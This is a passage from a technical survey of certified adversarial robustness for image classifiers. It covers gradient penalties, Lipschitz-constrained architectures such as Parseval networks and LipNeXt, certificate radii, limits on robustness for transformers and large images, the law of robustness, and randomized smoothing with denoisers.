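The gap widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected, because the approximation gets worse with distance. Adversarial training at a smaller budget might have done better in the first two columns. A heavier penalty raised the result at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Unlike FGSM training, the method did not need a random start to avoid collapse.

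Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier attempts to the activation function, the simple non-linear operation inside each unit. They trained ResNet-50 models that differed only in this function. With ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, the gradient penalty gave 16.94% clean and 6.82% robust accuracy. With GELU, a smooth alternative, it gave 60.34% and 30.00%. The same change raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training by only about one point, from 31.60% to 32.64%. A ReLU network's gradient jumps as the input crosses from one linear piece to the next, which gives gradient descent little information about how to reduce the penalty. The learning rate also had to start very low, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training.

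In a further experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its class gradients with the edges in the image, without penalising the gradients' size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy, which suggests that size is not the only property of the gradient that matters. They hope this could lead to architectures that rely on edges by design and are robust after ordinary training.

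### Second derivatives and the lack of a guarantee

Minimising a gradient penalty requires computing how each weight affects the input gradient, which means taking second derivatives, once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for this, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for their adversarial training. By the same count, one-step adversarial training needs four, one fewer than the gradient penalty. Penalising the Hessian directly would require third derivatives, which CURE avoids by comparing gradients at two points.

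None of these penalties guarantees that a particular image is safe. Training lowers the average slope or curvature around the training images, but the loss may be steeper around a test image. CURE's bound holds only if the loss is quadratic. The bound of Qin and colleagues is exact, and would certify an image if it kept the worst possible loss below log 2, since the true class would then always have a probability above one half. But the bound requires the true value of γ, which is a maximum that a gradient search may underestimate. A certificate requires a limit on the slope that provably holds for every perturbation within the budget, which a designer can obtain by restricting every layer of the network.

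## Enforcing smoothness by limiting every layer

If a designer knows how fast a network's scores can change, the margin of each prediction becomes a guarantee. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores and $L$ its Lipschitz constant, with changes to the image and to the scores both measured in ℓ2. An attacker who changes the image by δ can then move the scores by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this to prove that the prediction cannot change as long as

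$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where $M(x)$ is the margin.

To prove this, let $y$ be the predicted class and $j$ any other class. The attacker can change the answer to $j$ only by closing the gap $F_y-F_j$, which is at least $M(x)$. If the perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by a vector $v$, the gap shrinks by $v_j-v_y$. For a given length of $v$, this reduction is largest when $F_j$ rises and $F_y$ falls by the same amount, $\|v\|_2/\sqrt2$ each. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,\|v\|_2\le\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$, which is less than $M(x)$ for every $\delta$ within the radius.

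For an image with a margin of 0.8 and a network with $L=1$, the radius is 0.8/1.414 ≈ 0.57, slightly more than the conventional ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The calculation needs only the scores from one ordinary pass through the network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Computing a certificate for an image of 1024×1024 pixels took less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which has to classify many noisy copies of each image.

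### Why the limit has to come first

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. ReLU has a constant of 1. If 20 layers have a constant of 1.5 each, the product is $1.5^{20}\approx3{,}325$, and the radius for the same margin of 0.8 falls to 0.00017, far less than one colour step in a single value.

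The true constant may be much smaller than the product, because successive layers often stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged and the true constant is 1. On an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

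*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, gives tighter bounds than the product, but the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of activation units.

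Even knowing the constant exactly would not help much, because ordinary training does nothing to keep it small. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin started at 10.2 and reached zero at a distance of about 0.07. A network with $L=1$ had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Designers therefore limit the constant during training, usually by giving every layer a constant of at most 1.

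Orthogonal matrices are especially useful for this because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. All their singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along its main directions) therefore equal 1. A chain of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product bound is exact.

### Penalising departures from orthogonality

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pull each weight matrix $W$ towards orthogonality with the penalty

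$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|^2 .$$

Minimising this fully after every training step would be too slow. They take one step instead, which changes the weights to

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W .$$

This step moves a singular value σ to $\sigma+\beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 and would become 0.995 after a second step. Brau and colleagues point out that at this β the update is one step of a standard algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix.

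Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, need separate treatment. If the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, adding its input can raise the constant to 2, and stacking 20 such blocks could raise it to about a million. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant at 1.

The method's weakness is that the penalty competes with the training objective, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. A strict certificate would have to use their actual norms. Cisse and colleagues reported good clean accuracy and more robustness than ordinary networks. Qian and Wegman objected that the evidence for this and similar methods often came from tests with weak attacks or small perturbations, and that the results did not match those of adversarial training.

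### Formulas that guarantee the limit

A designer can instead train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it with a formula that keeps the layer within the limit for any θ. In the table, $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $D_{ii}=\sum_j|\theta^\top\theta|_{ij}$.

| Method | Weights of the layer | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | $\theta/\|\theta\|_2$ | largest is 1 |
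| AOL | $\theta D^{-1/2}$ | at most 1 |
| Cayley | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ | all 1 |
| SOC | $I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\dots$ | all 1 |

Spectral normalisation is the simplest method, but it shrinks all the singular values by the same factor, so 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5. Twenty such layers could shrink a difference between two images to about a millionth of its size, and without differences in the scores there is no margin. AOL rescales each column of θ separately, shrinking a column more if it overlaps with the others. If the columns are already at right angles, AOL only sets their lengths to 1, and the resulting matrix is orthogonal.

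The Cayley and SOC formulas always give orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, $A$ contains a single free number $a$, which SOC turns into a rotation by $a$ radians and Cayley into a rotation by $2\arctan a$. Training can therefore change the angle of rotation but cannot make the matrix stretch its input.

Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over an image, are harder to restrict. The Cayley method uses a Fourier transform to convert each layer into a set of small matrices, one per spatial frequency, and applies the formula to each matrix. SOC has to approximate its infinite series again for every input, even after training. All these methods have to evaluate their formula and differentiate through it for every layer at every training step, which has kept most of the networks fairly small.

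### Updates that stay orthogonal

The third approach starts with an orthogonal matrix and restricts the optimiser to steps that preserve orthogonality.

1. Compute the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to $W$.
2. Remove the part that would stretch or shrink inputs, leaving only directions of rotation.
3. Scale the rest by the learning rate to get a matrix $A$ with $A^\top=-A$.
4. Replace $W$ with $W\exp(A)$, where exp is the series that SOC uses.

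Since $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal, so is its product with $W$. Cisse and colleagues considered this kind of optimisation in 2017 but rejected it because it required too much computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces the computation by using only the first few terms of the series, which are enough because large networks train with small learning rates, so $A$ is small. For a rotation by 0.01 radians in two dimensions, stopping at the $\tfrac12A^2$ term stretches lengths by about one part in 800 million.

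These errors still accumulate, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Omitting this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

### Activations that keep inputs apart

ReLU satisfies the limit but works poorly in these networks. When two images give a unit different negative values, ReLU turns both into zero, erasing the difference. Later layers can amplify whatever difference remains in an ordinary network, but not in one with $L=1$. Qian and Wegman showed that if the network correctly classifies two images of different classes, their margins add up to at most √2 times the distance between their score vectors. Any distance lost in any layer therefore limits the margins.

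The absolute value function $|x|$ is a small example. Suppose the first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, which has the same length as $x$. ReLU sets one of the two to zero, and a final layer of norm 1 that treats both units equally gives $|x|/2$, which has half the slope of $|x|$. If the activation instead sorts the pair, the result is $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$. Subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives exactly $|x|$.

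This sorting activation is called MinMax, or GroupSort when the groups are larger. It only rearranges values, so it preserves the norm of its input. Qian and Wegman used a two-sided ReLU, which keeps the positive and negative parts as separate outputs. They also replaced max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, with the ℓ2 norm of the window. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual networks with ReLU and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still approximate any scalar function with that constant, though the networks may have to be large.

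### Losses that enlarge margins

A network can satisfy the limit and still have margins close to zero, in which case its certificates are valid but useless. To certify an image at radius ε, the network needs a margin above $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, which is about 0.71 for $L=1$ and ε = 0.5. A hinge loss penalises any shortfall directly:

$$\max\{0,\ \sqrt2L\varepsilon-M(x)\}.$$

An image with a margin of 0.8 would add nothing to this loss, while one with a margin of 0.3 would add 0.41.

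Tsuzuku and colleagues added $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ to every wrong class's score during training before applying the usual loss, which pushes the right class to lead by more than that amount. If ε is too large, the network does best by giving the same answer for every image. GloRo adds an extra class meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the required margin according to which class is the closest competitor. Logit annealing reduces the reward for images that already have more than enough margin, so that training concentrates on the others.

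Qian and Wegman removed parts of their design one at a time. The table shows the effect on MNIST under a 1,000-step attack with a large ℓ2 budget of 3.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average margin | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 98.7% | 2.8 | 20.3% |
| Ordinary ReLU | 98.0% | 2.5 | 15.1% |
| Max-pooling | 98.8% | 1.3 | 9.9% |
| No margin term in the loss | 99.2% | 2.2 | 8.9% |
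| No limit on the weights | 99.4% | 68.3 | 0% |

The network without limits had by far the largest margins and no robustness. When the attack took a million steps instead of 1,000, the full design's accuracy hardly changed, at 20.1%, while that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 51.5% to 7.6%. The comparison is unfair because their network was trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, but the full design's stability is what a limit on the slope should produce.

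### LipNeXt

Until recently, most networks of this kind had fewer than 100 million weights and did poorly on ImageNet. LipNeXt, from January 2026, has up to two billion weights. It avoids convolutions because Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution acting on each channel separately preserves lengths only if it shifts the whole channel by some number of pixels, possibly flipping its sign. The proof assumes that pixels shifted off one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge.

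LipNeXt therefore uses such shifts directly. One block works as follows.

1. Add a learned pattern that marks each position in the image.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one pixel up, and as many down, left and right. Leave the rest in place.
4. Undo the mixing with $R^\top$, then apply a second orthogonal matrix.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the others unchanged.

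The shifts let information travel between neighbouring pixels, and over 32 blocks it can spread across much of the image. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. At the end, the network takes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all positions and computes the class scores from these norms.

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for LipNeXt and two earlier designs. The radii are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 in ℓ2.

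| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet layers | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
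| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt is better at the smallest radius but worse at the other two, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Generated images help every design, as they do in adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and according to Brau and colleagues, its CIFAR-10 measurements imply that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

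On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1.

| Network | Weights | Clean (36/255 version) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (radius 1 version) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
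| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement at radius 1 is large, though the only earlier network in that comparison is small. At 36/255, the two-billion-weight network is only half a point ahead of BRONet with generated images, despite having about 23 times as many weights. LipNeXt has a clearer advantage in training speed. The one-billion-weight version took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight GPUs, against 10.5 for BRONet, because it can use 16-bit arithmetic and does not need Fourier transforms. Low clean accuracy remains a serious weakness, compared with 78.80% for the most robust adversarially trained ImageNet model on RobustBench.

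### Comparing ℓ2 certificates with ℓ∞ robust accuracy

LipNeXt's 55.8% at 108/255 is not directly comparable with the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, because changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation about four times as long in ℓ2 as the certified radius. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to 108/√3072 ≈ 1.9 colour steps. For a 224×224 ImageNet photograph, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers less than one colour step.

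The fairest available comparison is with the MeanSparse network that has 87.28% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That is still about 31 points above LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a slightly smaller radius, although certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

In principle the certificate also works for ℓ∞, with 2 in place of √2 and $L$ measured in that norm. But most designs rely on orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 lengths but can increase ℓ∞ lengths.

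### Attention has no limit

Most large language models and many image models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. Attention replaces each part of the input (a token) with a weighted average of all the parts. The weights come from products of the tokens with each other, which makes the slope unbounded. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any of the usual norms.

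For example, suppose an input has three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $t$ and $-t$. The score between two tokens is their product, so the first token has a score of 0 with all three, averages them equally, and its output is 0. If the first token moves slightly away from zero, its weights shift towards one of the outer tokens, and its output changes at a rate of $\tfrac13+\tfrac23t^2$, which is about 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$.

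Several replacements avoid this. One computes the weights from squared distances instead of products, which gives a bound that depends on the number of tokens but not on their size (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). LipsFormer also replaces the other unsuitable parts of the transformer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds a transformer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for inputs within a bounded region.

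So far, tight limits have greatly reduced the accuracy of transformers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% raised the bound on the constant to $10^{264}$, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

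### What the certificate depends on

A stable answer can still be wrong. For example, a network that answers "cat" for every image has an unlimited radius everywhere. Certified accuracy excludes such errors, but computing it requires labels, which a deployed system does not have.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately each layer's spectral norm is computed. Power iteration, a common way to estimate this norm, repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large. If each of 32 layers exceeded its limit by 1%, the true constant could be 1.37 times the reported one, and the guaranteed radius 27% smaller than reported.

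Such errors have occurred in practice. Brau and colleagues describe a project that formally verified a certifier for GloRo networks and found exploitable flaws in the original code. In one demonstration, that code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also warn that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its guarantee depend on the arithmetic of the whole system. Methods that approach the norm from above don't have the problem that power iteration has.

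### Can a smooth classifier be accurate?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that smoothness and accuracy do not conflict on standard image data, despite the low accuracy of these networks. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label. The smallest such distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, or 54 colour steps. Perturbing both images by 8/255 can bring them only 16 steps closer. They found similar gaps on MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet, after excluding a few duplicate and very noisy images.

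They then proved that a gap of at least $2r$ between classes is enough for a smooth and perfectly accurate classifier. Give each class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the nearest image of class }i}{r}$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of class $y$ has a score of 0 for $y$ and at least 2 for every other class. Changing the image by up to $r$ changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can fall below $y$.

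The proof is correct, but its "nearest image" is chosen from all possible images of a class. With only the training images, the rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does badly on photographs. Separation in a data set also establishes little about the classes themselves, since almost any two photographs differ by a large amount in at least one colour value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not show whether the classes are separated in the underlying distribution, and the invalid CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that they are not.

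Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. In their experiments, adversarial training and TRADES made networks smoother around the data but left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES.

### How large a smooth network has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give another reason why such classifiers are hard to obtain. They consider a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the noise, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

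$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Merely fitting $n$ examples takes about $n$ parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof first estimates the probability that a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits random labels of +1 and −1. It assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of the distribution. The function therefore gives one of the two labels with a probability of only about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so it fits all $n$ examples with a probability of about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Among $N$ such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N$ times as large. A model with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like $e^p$ distinct functions, so a fit is very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

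For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. By this formula, cutting $p$ from $nd$ to $nd/100$ would raise the lowest possible constant tenfold. The number of parameters needed may be much lower, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Allowing for this, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, though they call the estimate highly speculative. The largest LipNeXt model has $2\times10^9$ parameters.

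This is compatible with the result of Yang and colleagues, whose proof places no limit on the size of the classifier. A smooth and accurate classifier may exist but be too large for anyone to have trained. However, the law applies only to models that fit noise in the labels. Without noise, a small smooth classifier could be perfect, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early might avoid the requirement. The law also describes how well a model fits its training data, so it does not directly predict robust accuracy on new images.

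Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data within a bounded region. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that others have extended the law from squared error to common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) showed that the original bound holds under a milder form of isoperimetry if $p$ is not too large compared with $n$. For larger models, the guaranteed bound falls to about $n\sqrt d/p$. A smooth fit might then need only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 2.8 million instead of 154 million.

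LipNeXt provides some empirical evidence that larger networks are more robust. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width, which gave it about 16 times as many weights, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 blocks did not help. Architecture also matters. Peter cites a proof that one simple kind of model, whose random features are never trained, stays non-robust however large it is.

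## Enforcing smoothness by averaging over random noise

Limiting every layer's Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee but restricts what the network can learn. Randomized smoothing leaves the network unconstrained and smooths its predictions instead. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent class. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this procedure, using tools from differential privacy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the strongest guarantee possible from the votes alone. This guarantee assumes nothing about the network, so it also covers transformers, whose attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

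If $f$ is the original or "base" classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+z)=c\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value. Let $p$ be a lower bound on the top class's share of the noisy copies, and suppose it is above one half. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

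can change the answer. $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single value by its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand values by 8 steps each.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes at a distance $D$ from the image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy across it, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share $\Phi(D/\sigma)$ of the copies therefore stays on the same side as the image. Setting this share equal to $p$ gives $D = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. In the example, the top class starts with 99% of the copies. Its share falls to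 91% when the attacker moves the image 0.5 towards the boundary, to 63% at a distance of 1, and to 50% at 1.16.

Real boundaries are not flat, but no other shape is worse for the defender. When the attacker moves the image by δ, the probability of drawing a particular noisy image $u$ changes by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(u-x)-\|\delta\|_2^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This factor depends only on how far $u$ lies from $x$ in the direction of δ. Among base classifiers that give the top class a share $p$ at $x$, the one that loses the most votes after the move makes its errors where the factor is largest, which is everywhere beyond some plane perpendicular to δ. That plane is a flat boundary, so the flat case gives the lowest share that any such classifier could have after the move. Knowing $p$ alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the base classifier might have such a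 boundary.

Smoothing does not make a linear classifier more robust, because its boundary is already flat. In the classifier with 3,072 inputs, an image with a score of 1.5 lies 1.35 from the boundary in ℓ2, with or without the vote. A deep network can gain a lot, because an attack may find small regions of wrong answers that contain too few random copies to change the vote.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. They proved that if $P_c(x)$ is the share of class $c$, then $\Phi^{-1}(P_c(x))$ changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. The attacker has to lower this value for the top class, A, until it meets that of a rival, B, so the answer is safe within

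$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If nothing more is known about the rival than that its share is at most $1-p_A$, this reduces to the simpler formula.

### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute the exact shares for a deep network, so the defender has to estimate them. Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
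2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many belong to that class.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound $p$ on the class's true share, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

If σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.15. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the estimate is less certain, so the radius falls to about 0.99.

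The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. A class with a true share $p$ wins all $n$ votes with probability $p^n$, so even a unanimous vote shows only, with 99.9% confidence, that the share is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For $n$ = 100,000 this bound is 0.99993, and the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying 4σ would take about 220,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ about 24 million. This limit applies even to a network that gives the same answer for every input, whose true radius is infinite.

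In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certified radius is much faster because the defender only has to identify the most common class. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. The procedure still abstains when the leading class's margin is too small to be statistically significant, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may bring two classes almost level. The system then often gives no answer.

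Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, because even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high and reducing it takes many more copies. The need for more copies seems overstated, because lowering the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The computation required per image is a more serious problem, and a user who needs certainty has to use a deterministic certificate.

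### Large images and ℓ∞ budgets

As with the deterministic certificates, an ℓ2 radius $R$ covers ℓ∞ changes only up to $R/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The radius of 1.16 becomes about 5/255 on a 32×32 colour image, where $\sqrt d$ is 55, and less than 1/255 on a 224×224 image, where $\sqrt d$ is 388.

The conventional ℓ∞ budgets are too big to certify on large photographs. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 25% of test images at 1.75, while the best adversarially trained network has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. They achieved higher certified accuracy at smaller budgets, with 68.2% at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 38.2% at 1/255 on ImageNet.

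Other kinds of noise do not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. Within a family of bell-like distributions, none beats Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proved a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the top class's share. A method could avoid the limit by using more information about the base classifier, but one algorithm of this kind is 100 times slower.

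Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution need not weaken the guarantee, because a larger image tolerates more noise. A 224×224 photograph has 16 values for each value in a 56×56 version of the same scene, and averaging them reduces the noise fourfold. The defender can therefore use four times as much noise and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. Since $\sqrt d$ is also four times as large, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The argument is correct in principle, but researchers have used much the same noise levels, from 0.25 to 1.0, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

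*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) says that even the ℓ2 radius has an upper limit that shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, and proposes smoothing in lower dimensions as a remedy. However, the formula for this limit also includes the typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise grows as $\sqrt d$. The two factors cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ regardless of image size.

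### Training a classifier to tolerate noise

The guarantee holds for any base classifier but is useless if the classifier fails on noisy images. On a 224×224 photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, more than a hundred times the usual certified radius. Ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the training images. Their ResNet-50 reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

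Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, with an attack on the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. If $F_y(u)$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$ on a noisy image $u$, their attacker looks for the nearby image $x'$ that maximises

$$-\log\,\mathbb E_z\big[F_y(x'+z)\big].$$

An earlier attack maximised the average loss, $\mathbb E_z[-\log F_y(x'+z)]$, and did not work well. A two-class example shows why the order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 on four noisy copies, and another gives it 0.4 on all four. The average loss is 2.38 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the earlier attack selects the first, even though the true class wins three of the four votes. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives losses of 0.39 and 0.92,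 so the new attack selects the second perturbation, under which the true class loses all four votes.

The attacker estimates the gradient from a sample of noisy copies. With a single copy, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, but it improved with more copies, up to about 128. Training used at most eight, because each one adds a pass through the network at every attack step. The network then learned from noisy versions of the adversarial examples. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave lower certified accuracy, because it does not train the network for the vote. The guarantee comes from the smoothing, so it would hold even if the training attack were weak.

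### Removing the noise before classification

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser $D$ in front of it, so that each vote is $f(D(x+z))$. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together form one base classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points out that this denoiser has a much easier task than those in earlier defences, because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added and need not identify the attacker's perturbation.

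They found that the denoiser worked better when trained to make the classifier give the same answer on the denoised image as on the clean one, rather than to match the clean image pixel by pixel, even though this left strange artefacts in the picture. Liao and colleagues had found much the same with their guided denoiser. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when the defender had no access to the classifier's weights and trained the denoiser on substitute networks. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing the models behind them. To save money they used only 100 noisy copies per image with σ = 0.25, which limits the certified radius to about 0.37 at 99.9% confidence.

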